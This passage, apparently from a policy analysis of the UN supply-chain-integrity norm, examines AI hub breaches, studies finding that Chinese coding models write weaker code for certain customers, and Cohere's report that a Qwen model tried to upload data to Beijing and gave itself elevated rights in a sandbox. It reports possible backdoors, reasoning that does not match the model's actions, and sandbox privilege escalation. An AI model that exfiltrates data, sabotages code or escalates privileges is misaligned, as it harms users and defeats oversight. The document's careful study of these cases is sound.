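Norm 13(i) applies even when no state is behind the tampering, and the laws suggested in the 2021 guidance would apply to ordinary criminals. Integrity360 and TechRadar describe the LiteLLM attackers, known as TeamPCP, as financially motivated. The norm supports a criminal investigation of such a group, and under norm 13(d), also from 2015, states should cooperate against criminal uses of ICT. Neither norm justifies blaming a government merely because a criminal lives in its territory, but a state that knew about the group and protected it would be much harder to excuse.

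The distinction between crime and espionage may not last, however. A thief with working keys to a defence company can sell them to an intelligence service, which could then use them to alter another product.

The agents in the Hugging Face breach exploited weaknesses on purpose, in the sense that doing so helped them towards a goal, but no person had chosen Hugging Face as a target, so the breach was neither a normal crime nor a simple accident. If the agents had altered a popular model, the word "introduction" in the UN guidance would have fit awkwardly, because it suggests that someone intended the change. Users would still have needed protection, so it is sensible to treat such a change as a hidden function when deciding whether to remove it, and to consider intent separately, when assigning blame.

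For accidents of this kind, reasonable steps would mean requiring AI developers to contain dangerous tests and report failures quickly. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has called for mandatory disclosure whenever an AI agent carries out a cyberattack, according to The Next Web. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists legal liability for autonomous agents as an unresolved question. An ordinary flaw in a hub's software that has not been used in an attack falls under norm 13(j), which covers reporting vulnerabilities.

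### Special protection for hubs

States have a good argument for treating the largest hubs as critical infrastructure. Norm 13(f), against intentionally damaging such infrastructure, would then protect them more directly than 13(i) does. Under the norms, each state decides which infrastructure it considers critical, so the United States could designate a hub without a new UN agreement. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace made a similar argument for the "public core" of the internet, the shared systems that everyone's connections depend on. No state appears to have proposed treating model hubs this way at the UN.

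The restraint would still have gaps, because a spy might argue that copying private datasets damages nothing, or that altering a single model leaves the hub working.

People who publish freely have reason to fear the duties such protection could bring. In 2023 the Python Software Foundation warned that the European Union's proposed Cyber Resilience Act could make it liable for code that other people distribute through PyPI. In response, legislators created lighter duties for organisations that support open-source software. If a hub had to approve every upload, the paperwork might deter a student with a small model but not a large company, which would hire someone to handle it. Central approval would also give the hub's home government an easy way to keep out foreign models or unwelcome research. Anyone who broke into the approval system could make a malicious file look official.

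The objection is strong against licensing publishers or checking all content in advance, but much weaker against security duties for the hub. Hugging Face reached about $100 million in annual recurring revenue in 2026, according to The Stack, and can afford duties that might overwhelm a volunteer project. A state could require a hub of that size to keep records of every change, report breaches and block files that run code when loaded unless the user agrees. It could also require the hub to prevent reuse of deleted accounts' names, which would place almost no burden on honest publishers.

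## Coding models that write weaker code for some customers

After the LiteLLM attack, anyone could compare the altered package with its clean source. Coding models pose a harder problem for norm 13(i) because the code they write may contain a flaw even if no one has tampered with anything.

Three companies reported in 2025 and 2026 that Chinese open-weight models write less secure code when the instructions mention Tibet, the US government or a Hong Kong democracy group. The pattern looks a little like the triggers that researchers plant in models, but nobody has shown that anyone planted this one.

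All three companies have a commercial interest in the subject. CrowdStrike sells cybersecurity software. Booz Allen Hamilton is a US defence contractor that also sells AI evaluation. Hirundo markets altered versions of Chinese models, so it profits if customers think the originals need fixing.

### CrowdStrike and DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The researchers ran the model's weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

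The researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and changed only the end of its standing instruction, for example by adding "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the instruction, for a total of 30,250 runs. A second language model scored every answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person scored 85 of the answers as a check, and the second model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

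When the instruction named no customer or place, 19% of the answers were vulnerable. The rate was 27.2% when the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is a relative increase of 43%, or about eight percentage points, though CrowdStrike described it as almost 50%.

Each version of the instruction produced 250 answers, so the Tibet figure means 68 were vulnerable, about 20 more than the baseline rate would give. A single gap of that size is weak evidence when researchers have tried 120 variations, because chance alone would probably produce one or two as large. CrowdStrike has stronger evidence in the significant increases it found for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, because anyone familiar with Chinese censorship would have predicted those three topics.

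At least one attempt to reproduce the result failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, an online post by gersonkroiz, describes testing two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, without seeing a noticeable difference. Simpler yes-or-no grading and a public test set of 282 samples gave the same result.

This result is a reason for caution, but it does not refute CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 answers per trigger, a test would miss an eight-point gap more than half the time. The graders also rated about 85% of the baseline answers as vulnerable, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. The researchers said that they had no security background and that CrowdStrike had left out details they might have needed.

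### Booz Allen and the US government persona

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) tested four Chinese models and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in more than 2,800 trials. In the main comparison, the testers asked each model for the same program with and without a statement that it was for the US government, then measured the change in a vulnerability score.

| Model | Change in vulnerability score for the US government |
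|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% |

The controls included uncontroversial customers, such as a local restaurant and a football fan club. Booz Allen also paired requests about China with similar ones about Russia to test whether the models were less helpful with American government work in general. The Chinese models were far more likely to help with the requests about Russia.

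It is hard to know how reliable the 130% figure is. Booz Allen counts 3,389 runs in its technical appendix but scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities because of refusals. That averages fewer than eight scored programs for each combination of model and trigger, although the testers repeated some combinations more than others. The scored programs are also not a random sample, because the models' refusals determined which ones the testers could score. The company published the percentages without error ranges.

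Booz Allen wrote that Chinese models generally produced less secure code, but Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out that Kimi had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models, including Claude. Booz Allen (2026) headlined its announcement with the claim that Chinese models "produced and obfuscated vulnerable code", which suggests intent. In the report, however, the company said it had no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally and had not seen models inserting backdoors. It still recommended banning the Chinese models from US government and critical infrastructure work.

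Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Fox News that the evidence was insufficient to verify the causal claims or extend them to Chinese models in general. He also thought the prompts were unnatural because a government employee would be unlikely to mention working for an agency like the FBI. Booz Allen replied that introducing specific context is a best practice in such tests.

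Lennart Heim, an AI researcher formerly at RAND, found the study credible but doubted that the difference in security was large in practice. He also responded to the criticism that the prompts were unnatural, saying that coding agents often read existing files, and a licence notice at the top of a file may name the agency that owns it.

A Booz Allen representative told Fox News that the team used the Chinese models online, while the company's report also lists locally hosted copies. The distinction matters because an online service can add its own filters or instructions. The four Chinese developers did not respond to Fox News's requests for comment.

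### Hirundo's 19%

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes a narrower and cleaner experiment by Hirundo. The company ran Qwen3-Coder-30B itself and repeatedly asked it for the same web service, in which users sign up, log in and store a secret, changing only the customer. The model built 190 apps each for a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group, plus 380 for neutral customers.

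Hirundo attacked the running apps with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark, rather than asking another model to assess them. An app counted as hackable if at least one attack worked. About 70% of the US contractor's apps were hackable, compared with 59% of the Chinese contractor's.

The summary at the top of Hirundo's article says the model was "19% more likely" to produce a hackable app for the American customer. The arithmetic is simple:

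70% of 190 = 133 apps

59% of 190 ≈ 112 apps

133 ÷ 112 ≈ 1.19

The American customer therefore got 21 more hackable apps out of 190, a difference of 11 percentage points. The "19%" figure is also correct, but it is easy to mistake for the difference between the two rates.

Because a model's output varies from run to run, another 190 apps for each customer would give somewhat different rates. The usual estimate of that variation is the standard error:

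√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 190 + 0.59 × 0.41 ÷ 190) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points

The 95% range, about two standard errors on either side of the gap Hirundo measured, runs from roughly 1.5 to 20.5 points, so the true gap could be trivial or about twice the measured one. If the customer made no difference, a gap this large would still appear about one time in 40.

One in 40 is below the conventional threshold of 5%, but this was one of 14 available comparisons. Four kinds of customer make six pairs, and Hirundo measured both successful attacks and leaked secrets, which gives 12 comparisons. A smaller test, in which the prompt also asked for secure code, adds two more. With that many comparisons, there is roughly an even chance that at least one will fall below 5% by luck.

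The two other gaps in Hirundo's summary are similarly uncertain. About 47% of the apps written for the Hong Kong group let any logged-in user read everyone's secrets, compared with 37% of those written for neutral customers. With the security instruction, 74% of the apps written for the US contractor were hackable, compared with 59% of those written for neutral customers.

A common correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives 1.7% for three. Estimates from the published percentages put the p-values for all three gaps at about 2% or 3%, so they narrowly miss the corrected threshold. But the gaps come from separate sets of apps and all favour the customers Beijing would prefer. Luck would be a poor explanation if Hirundo had chosen these comparisons in advance. However, they use different measures and comparison groups, so Hirundo could have picked the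 most striking results.

Hirundo also chose the task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community. This choice does not undermine the later result for that task if all the apps in the main test were new, but the result is little evidence about the other ten tasks, let alone Chinese models in general. As of 1 November, anoni.net had found no outside replication and no response from the Qwen team.

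The code's overall failure rate may matter more to a buyer than the difference between customers. Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, observes that even the best-treated customer got an app that failed the benchmark more than half the time. All customers should test such code before using it.

### Sabotage, side effect or association

There are three main explanations for the gaps, and each predicts something different.

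Deliberate sabotage means that someone trained the model to write exploitable code for chosen targets. A saboteur would presumably want an effect strong enough to justify the risk of discovery, and flaws that anyone who knew about them could reliably exploit. The measured effects are weak by this standard. Qwen3-Coder produced 11 more hackable apps per hundred, on top of an already very high rate, whereas the trigger in Microsoft's Lazarus attack worked almost every time in one model.

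Some of the bad code would also be useless to a spy. When CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for code to process payments for a financial institution in Tibet, one answer was not valid code in the requested language. None of this rules out sabotage, because a patient saboteur might prefer a weak effect that looks like incompetence. But CrowdStrike thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained its model to write insecure code, and Heim called deliberate triggers of this kind "pretty implausible".

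CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is that the weaker code is a side effect of political training. Chinese rules require AI services to follow official values, so a developer may train a model to treat Falun Gong or Uyghur activism as bad. The model might then behave badly in general when those terms appear, including when it writes code. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do something objectionable in one narrow area worsens its behaviour in others.

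If political training is the cause, the worst code should appear on the subjects the training covers, alongside refusals, and the flaws should be of no consistent type. DeepSeek-R1's behavior fits that fairly well. It refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the program in detail in its reasoning. Political training is a less convincing explanation for weaker code written for a US federal agency, because Chinese censorship is mainly about what people say about China.

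Booz Allen recorded an example that suggests another way a model could end up writing weaker code for some customers. MiniMax M2.5 was asked for air-defence software, cited a rule against military work in its reasoning, and then wrote the code anyway. The code was buggier than usual and tried to load six software components that did not exist. The rule the model cited covers any country's military, so this kind of partial refusal does not require a bias against the United States.

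The third possibility is that the model picked up an association from its data without anyone training it on politics. Code connected with defence contractors may look different from code for a fan club, or come from older and worse examples. If so, gaps should also appear in Western models, and between customers with no political significance.

The evidence on Western models is thin. CrowdStrike published baseline rates for two of them but no vulnerability rates with the trigger words. Booz Allen said that Claude, the one American model it tested, "did not exhibit this behavior". Claude's code did not get worse for the US government, but its score improved by 18%, so an ordinary customer got weaker code than a federal agency did. That change was almost as large as MiniMax's deterioration and larger than DeepSeek's.

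A better test would be to have Western models write code for groups they were trained to treat as bad. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen both included Islamic State among their triggers, but neither published a separate result for it.

Related work suggests that small models that decide which requests to block differ in how strongly they are biased against requests about China. Leybovich (2026), in *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*, another Hirundo article, reports that on a 100-point scale of how much a request should be restricted, a Qwen-based model from the American company Perplexity scored requests about China 16 points higher than comparable requests. The gap was 5.1 points for Google's own model and almost zero for OpenAI's. These scores measure how willing a model is to block a request and do not show that it would write worse code.

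A bias can also spread without anyone copying the original weights. CrowdStrike tested a smaller model, based on Llama from the American company Meta, that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Its biases were often more extreme than R1's. A company that trains a model on the output of another company's model may therefore import a weakness that neither company knows about.

### What the altered Qwen model shows

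Hirundo changed Qwen3-Coder's weights to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, then repeated the experiment. According to Antipov (2026), in *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?*, an article on a Russian security site, the company said it had used no programming tasks or customer descriptions from the experiment to make the change. He gives these results:

| Comparison | Original model | Altered model |
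|---|---|---|
| Hackable: US v Chinese contractor | 70% v 59% | 56% v 55% |
| Leaks secrets: Hong Kong group v neutral | 47% v 37% | 26% v 30% |
| Hackable, with security instruction: US contractor v neutral | 74% v 59% | 49% v 48% |

Luria concludes that the experiment proves the weakness is in the weights. This is convincing if the gap is real, because Hirundo ran the model itself with the same settings each time. The experiment does not establish what caused the weakness.

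We would expect these results if political training caused the gaps, but they are also compatible with sabotage. A saboteur could have built on the same political associations, so removing those might disable the sabotage too. After the alteration, neutral customers' apps also leaked less often, and far fewer of them were hackable when the prompt asked for secure code. Hirundo therefore seems to have changed how the model writes this app for everyone, and a general improvement could shrink the gaps whatever their cause.

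It is uncertain whether the gap between the US and Chinese contractors disappeared, because the measured drop was ten points with a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The evidence is firmer for the Hong Kong group, where the change was about 14 points with a margin of 12. According to anoni.net's article, Hirundo's appendix also shows one remaining significant gap, between the US contractor and a neutral customer. Hirundo interprets the results as a shift in the effect from the customer's country to the type of organisation, which sounds like an association in the data.

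A useful control would be to alter the same model's responses on a subject other than politics by about as much. If altering its responses about football also closed the gap, politics would be a poor explanation for it. The developer's training records would be better evidence, because deliberate sabotage would probably have left examples that pair certain customers with insecure code. Hirundo accepts that its study cannot show whether anyone created the gap on purpose.

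### Whether a hidden function needs an author

The other four questions are easier to answer than whether somebody put the behaviour there. The weakness is hidden from the customer and quite possibly from the developer, and it is hard to find by ordinary means. Antipov reports that Hirundo ran a common code scanner on 1,840 apps and it flagged two, although real attacks succeeded against 1,144. By contrast, a customer can see a refusal to write code for Falun Gong and use another model.

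The harm clearly meets the test in the UN's 2021 guidance, since an app that shows every user's secrets to every other user has lost confidentiality. But the flaw is in the code the model writes, which is one step down the supply chain from the model itself. The people whose secrets leak may never learn that an AI model wrote the app.

Proving that the behaviour exists takes statistics, because a single insecure app proves nothing. Any laboratory can download Qwen3-Coder and repeat the test. Using about 1,900 apps per customer would reduce Hirundo's margin of error from ten points to three, and a government could easily run a test of that size. Testing more apps would not show what the developer intended.

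China could ask its developers to run such tests and fix what they find. The states where customers live can require security testing of all AI-written code in sensitive systems, which protects people whatever the cause of the weak code. Removing the customer's name from the prompt is easier but unreliable, for the reason Heim gave about licence notices.

The norm does not say whether a weakness must be intentional to count. One argument for requiring intent is that "function" ordinarily means something a product is supposed to do. The UN's words "introduction" and "embedding" also suggest a deliberate act. If every unintended weakness counted, norm 13(j), on reporting vulnerabilities, would have little left to cover. On this view, the coding gap is a vulnerability unless someone shows that it was deliberate. Uren similarly objects to Hirundo citing CrowdStrike's results as early evidence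 of "backdoors", because CrowdStrike itself suggested an accidental cause.

The case against requiring intent starts with the norm's stated purpose, which is user confidence. A Hong Kong activist whose messages leak is harmed even if the developer meant well. Intent is also nearly impossible to prove from a model's weights, so a strict requirement would reward saboteurs who made the result look like poor training. Unlike an ordinary bug, this weakness also depends on who the customer is, and that selectivity makes a backdoor useful to an attacker.

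The norm's wording allows a position between these. States should seek to prevent the *use* of harmful hidden functions, and someone can use a weakness that nobody planted. If an intelligence service read Hirundo's results and started searching for apps that Qwen3-Coder wrote for American contractors, it would be deliberately exploiting a gap that may have been accidental. The 2021 guidance supports treating such exploitation as the state's concern, because the laws it suggests would also cover exploiting weaknesses.

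A developer's responsibility also depends on what it knows. A company that trained a model to follow official politics, without knowing that this would weaken its code, has not sabotaged anyone. If a reliable test then shows that the model puts certain customers at risk, and the company keeps distributing it without a fix or a warning, the claim that the harm is accidental becomes much harder to defend. The same applies to a government that requires the political training and learns of its effect on code. The published studies do not yet give either of them reliable evidence of harm, because an attempt to replicate CrowdStrike's result failed and no one outside Hirundo has tested its result.

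## The Qwen model that tried to upload a file to Beijing

The studies of weaker code compared averages over hundreds of programs. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported a single event that looked much more like spying. During a security test, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba, had tried to upload data to a storage address in Beijing just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools.

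Cohere published a record of the attempt, and its critics mostly dispute what the attempt means. Nobody has shown that anyone deliberately built the behaviour into the model, and the follow-up tests fit an unintended result of training better than a planted backdoor. Cohere also has a stake in the answer because it competes with Qwen and sells its own models to companies and governments as a "sovereign AI" provider, as AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026), a Reuters story, points out.

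### The test

Users had downloaded the model from Hugging Face more than three million times by late October, according to Cornelißen's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026). Pillar Security's researchers altered the same model for their BadEngram demonstration.

Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on 26 October, describes an evaluation in a sandbox, a closed test environment with no internet access. The task was purely defensive and came from CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents that do a security analyst's work. The model had to write a rule to detect when someone downloads a malicious script with curl, a common file-transfer tool, and then runs it.

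*Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) retells step by step what the model did instead. The model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read the network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string with curl to an Alibaba Cloud storage bucket (an online folder with its own web address) in Beijing, and checked whether the upload had worked. The sandbox blocked the request. On a developer's laptop, Cohere wrote, it "would have reached the foreign server before anyone noticed".

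The command contained only the test string, not the folder listing or network settings that the model had just read (Franzen, 2026, *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*).

Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the model wrote a correct rule when researchers ran the same prompt again. The company calculated that a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could see up to 100 such attempts. That extrapolation is shaky because, if the one published case is the only one Cohere saw, the true rate could plausibly be over five times higher or about forty times lower. The rate also combines all of Cohere's tests, so the rate for this task could be quite different.

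### Replaying the command

To look for a cause, Cohere gave the model the beginning of its own command and collected hundreds of completions. In 23% to 36% of them, the model wrote 169.254.169.254, the address from which servers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to take credentials. But ordinary cloud software routinely contacts the same address, so a model that had learned from many cloud scripts would probably write it often.

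Cohere then added the option that tells curl to save a download to disk. The share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share naming a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. The second increase looks alarming until one divides it by the first:

0.5% ÷ 4% ≈ 13% of completions with an address

23% ÷ 92% = 25% of completions with an address

Watchlisted hosts therefore roughly doubled as a share of the addresses. The rest of the 46-fold increase came from the model writing far more addresses of every kind, which is unsurprising after an option that needs an address.

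The security company Check Point ran a more informative experiment, published on 29 October as *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). It kept the recorded command up to the end of the test string, cut off the destination and had the model finish the line 64 times. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, reports that the model produced 52 different hosts, including some that looked like local machines and some that were not valid addresses.

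A spy needs somewhere to collect the data. If someone had trained the model to send files to one collection point, most of the 64 replays should have used that address. But the replays used 52 different hosts. The most common one can have appeared at most 13 times, about a fifth of the total, because the other 51 each appeared at least once.

The replays are weaker evidence against a general preference for Alibaba's servers, because every bucket has its own host name and dozens of different hosts could belong to one company. According to Cornelißen, an Alibaba Cloud host was the most common destination the model made up in Cohere's own completions. An earlier batch of 64 addresses also included Amazon and Microsoft hosts and placeholders.

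Check Point also started some replays from an earlier point, where the model was checking for curl and a similar tool, wget. Swapping the order of the two names changed how often the model then wrote a network command with curl. Such a small change should not affect a well-designed spying function, although it might affect a trigger that depends on exact wording.

Neither company's replays show how often the model would start an upload by itself, because they all begin after it has started using a tool. Check Point acknowledged this. Cohere has released the trace and its raw tokens, so anyone with the weights could give the model the original text and calculate the probability that it starts a command.

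### Spying or a habit from training

People understandably suspected that someone had planted exfiltration (secretly sending data out) in the model. It surveyed the machine first, the address was on its developer's own cloud, and its reasoning gave no warning. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, found the last point the most disturbing because monitoring the model's reasoning would not have prevented the attempt (林 (2026), in *加國 Cohere 揭露：阿里巴巴 AI 模型曾嘗試連線北京伺服器 引發資安疑慮*, a Taiwanese report). Someone could certainly plant such behaviour. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and model files can make coding agents carry out malicious actions. A careful thief might also send a harmless string first to test the route.

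A problem for this theory is that the destination bucket may never have existed, in which case nobody could have been collecting data there. When Franzen sent a request to the same address, the server replied that the bucket did not exist. It could still have existed on the day of the test, since an owner who had been found out would have had good reason to delete it.

The other main explanation is a habit left over from training. Developers teach a model to act as an agent by putting it through thousands of simulated tasks and rewarding it when it succeeds. If Alibaba's simulations regularly saved files to Alibaba's own storage, the model could have learned to do that by default. *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report, describes this mechanism. Cohere named it as a possible cause, and co-founder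 Ivan Zhang told TechCrunch that intent is very hard to determine and that Cohere's own models had picked up strange habits in training.

Another of Cohere's tests fits this explanation. Qwen tried to create a disk in the computer's memory without administrator rights. When the system blocked this, Qwen used a Linux feature to give itself those rights in a private part of the system. This is worrying in an agent, but it is hard to see what Beijing would gain from it.

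Several developers suggested a more innocent explanation, that the model was generating harmless traffic to test its detection rule. This explains why it used curl but doesn't explain the upload very well, because the rule was supposed to catch downloads. Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, called the story overblown and guessed that the behaviour was a training artefact. The developer Eugene Cheah asked whether a future Cohere model would deserve the same suspicion if it wrote code that pointed back to Cohere's training environment.

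The training explanation seems the most likely, partly because it also accounts for the mixture of real, local and invalid addresses. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), another summary of TechCrunch's report, says the researchers quoted there also preferred this explanation. According to Сизов, one early sceptic was convinced by the trace that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses, but saw no evidence that Alibaba had installed a backdoor or that the model had deliberately hidden its intentions.

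Alibaba had not commented publicly by 27 October, and had not answered questions from VentureBeat or The Register. Reuters had tried to reach the company outside business hours.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

| Evidence | If someone planted it | If it is a training habit | Findings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | One or a few addresses that somebody controls | Many addresses, some of them invented | 52 hosts in 64 replays, and an error from the Beijing bucket |
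| Trigger | A condition that reliably starts an upload | Rare uploads with no clear condition | A normal answer when Cohere repeated the prompt |
| Content | Eventually, real files or passwords | Test strings and placeholders | A fixed test string |
| Other developers' models | Nothing similar | Similar uploads, perhaps to their own developers' clouds | No published comparison |
| Training records | Examples that teach secret uploads | Ordinary tasks that save files to Alibaba's storage | Not public |

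A repeatable trigger would be the strongest evidence of a backdoor because any laboratory could check it. One normal answer to a repeated prompt only rules out a trigger in the prompt that works nearly every time. If the real rate for this task is one in 100,000, investigators would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a single upload:

(1 − 1/100,000)^300,000 ≈ 0.05

A comparison would take far less work. Researchers could run Check Point's 64 replays on open-weight models from Meta, OpenAI and DeepSeek within a day or so. If the American models wrote Amazon addresses as readily as Qwen writes Alibaba ones, Qwen's behaviour would need little further explanation. If only Qwen favoured its developer's servers, the result would raise suspicion but still fit the training explanation, since developers train their models in different environments.

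Alibaba Cloud should be able to tell from its server records whether the bucket ever existed, who owned it and whether other copies of the model sent anything there. A live bucket full of files from unrelated users would be hard to explain as an accident. The training records would show what the model was trained to do. But Alibaba controls both sets of records, and a company that had planted a backdoor would not hand over honest ones. An investigator should also confirm that the tested weights match the official release, to rule out an altered copy like the one in the BadEngram demonstration.

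### An observed act and a proven function

Cohere observed the attempted upload, but nobody has identified what triggers it or a purpose behind it, so nobody has shown that it is a *function*. Nobody yet knows whether someone put the behaviour there, which is the first of the five questions.

The behaviour was certainly hidden from users, and possibly from Alibaba. Cornelißen points out that Cohere noticed it only by looking at the blocked calls. The test string was worthless and never left the sandbox, so no confidentiality was lost. An agent that uploaded a customer's files in the same way would breach confidentiality, whatever the reason. If a bucket name is free, a stranger may also be able to register it and receive whatever other copies of the model send there, much as researchers took over abandoned account names on model hubs. A spy with no connection to Alibaba could then exploit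 the behaviour, even if it was accidental.

Who should act depends on why the model tried to upload the file. If a Chinese agency or company planted the behavior, China should have prevented it. If it is an unintended result of training, it is closer to a vulnerability under norm 13(j), which someone should report and Alibaba should fix. In both cases, governments that use the model can block their AI agents from contacting unapproved addresses.

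### The headlines

The Reuters headline that AsiaOne carried said the model had "secretly tried" to reach a Beijing server, but the story said Cohere could not determine whether the behaviour was deliberate. "Secretly" suggests a plan to deceive, and the only evidence of one was that the model's reasoning did not match what it did next. That reasoning also referred to an earlier conversation that never took place, which suggests confusion at least as much as deception. To its credit, Reuters called Cohere a rival in the headline.

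VentureBeat's headline said the model tried to "phone home", although Franzen's article reported that the address returned an error. The headline of Antipov (2026), *Просили написать правило для антивируса — получили curl-запрос в Пекин* ("They asked for an antivirus rule and got a curl request to Beijing"), is more literal, but the summary beneath it describes the model's first steps as reconnaissance. Cohere's title mentioned only "concerning behavior", but its co-founder Nick Frosst said that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting", which extends one rare event in one model to a whole family.

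A government that based a complaint on these headlines would be alleging deliberate deception and a working collection point. It could prove neither, so the complaint would not meet the UN experts' call for substantiated accusations. A competitor's claim needs particular care when that competitor also wants governments to clarify their restrictions on Chinese AI. China could respond without defending Alibaba's intentions, by inviting any laboratory to download the model, repeat Check Point's replays and count the addresses.

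## Censorship and political alignment required by the state

Nobody could show that anyone had taught Qwen to upload files. The source of political censorship is much clearer, because Chinese law requires companies to keep certain content out of their AI services. Whether norm 13(i) covers this censorship depends on whether a behaviour counts as hidden when the government has published the rule behind it, and whether a distorted answer is the kind of harm the norm addresses.

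Under the UN's 2021 guidance, an answer distorted by state-required censorship or political alignment probably does not fall under the supply chain integrity norm. Foreign users still have a reasonable complaint, since developers rarely tell them which subjects the political training covered. But interpreting the norm broadly enough to include that complaint would also give governments a new argument for suppressing speech.

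### What Chinese rules require

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses such a service to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and avoid content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. It also prohibits terrorist, obscene and false material. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain the model and tell the authorities. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator.

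These rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies that develop AI without offering it to that public, so the text does not clearly require a developer to censor a model that only foreigners download. But Alibaba and DeepSeek also serve Chinese users, and making a version with different political content for everyone else would cost extra.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) supplies the technical detail. This standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is recommended, not compulsory, but officials wrote it partly to support the filing process, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has good reason to follow it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, MiniMax and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it.

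The standard lists 31 risks. Eight of them are violations of socialist core values, and the other 23 concern discrimination, business misconduct, individual rights and unreliable answers. Its requirements affect a model at several stages:

| Stage | What the provider should do | Does the effect travel with the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing data | Reject any source in which over 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy" | Yes |
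| Filtering data | Filter everything, so that at least 96% of a manual sample and 98% of an automated one is acceptable | Yes |
| Later training | Retrain the model using questions that provoke risky answers | Yes |
| Testing | Show that at least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks, and that the model refuses the right questions | Yes, if the developer trains the model to pass |
| Running the service | Check what users type, employ monitors and suspend persistent offenders | No |

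A "source" can be a whole website, so if 6% of a news site's content breaks the rules, the developer should exclude the entire site from training, including the 94% that complies. Developers can also use approved collections. *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure* (Cowhig, 2026) describes one, the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus, which is now in its fourth version. Cowhig thinks it serves both ideology and better performance in Chinese.

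The content test applies to the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a company should not be able to pass by putting a filter in front of an uncensored model. This helps explain why foreign users find political alignment in weights they run on their own computers.

The standard also limits how often a model may refuse. The provider keeps one bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 from each:

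95% of 300 = at least 285 refusals of forbidden questions

5% of 300 = at most 15 refusals of permitted questions

The permitted questions must cover China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs". An answer that harms the national image counts against the model in the separate content test, so a developer who wants to pass both tests has reason to train the model to answer favourably rather than refuse.

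CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in its summary *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* that it is unclear how closely companies follow these rules in their rush to release new models.

### Refusals, omissions and false statements

Users can see when a model refuses to answer, but they will notice an omission only if they already know the missing fact. A model can also state something false or present an official position as undisputed. A test that combines all of these into one percentage gives little idea of how easily a user could spot the problem.

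In a peer-reviewed paper published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu compared Chinese and foreign models on 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more inaccurate statements, according to *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), the Chinese version of anoni.net's article on Qwen. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models. A short answer can still contain the essential fact, so length is only a rough guide to omission.

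In a September 2025 evaluation, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards institute, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it used for comparison. This ratio does not show how often a user would encounter such an answer. NIST is also part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI exports.

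*Analysis of LLM Bias* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) likewise found more Chinese state propaganda in DeepSeek-R1's answers than in those of OpenAI's o3-mini-high. One of the researchers works at Taiwan's National Defense University.

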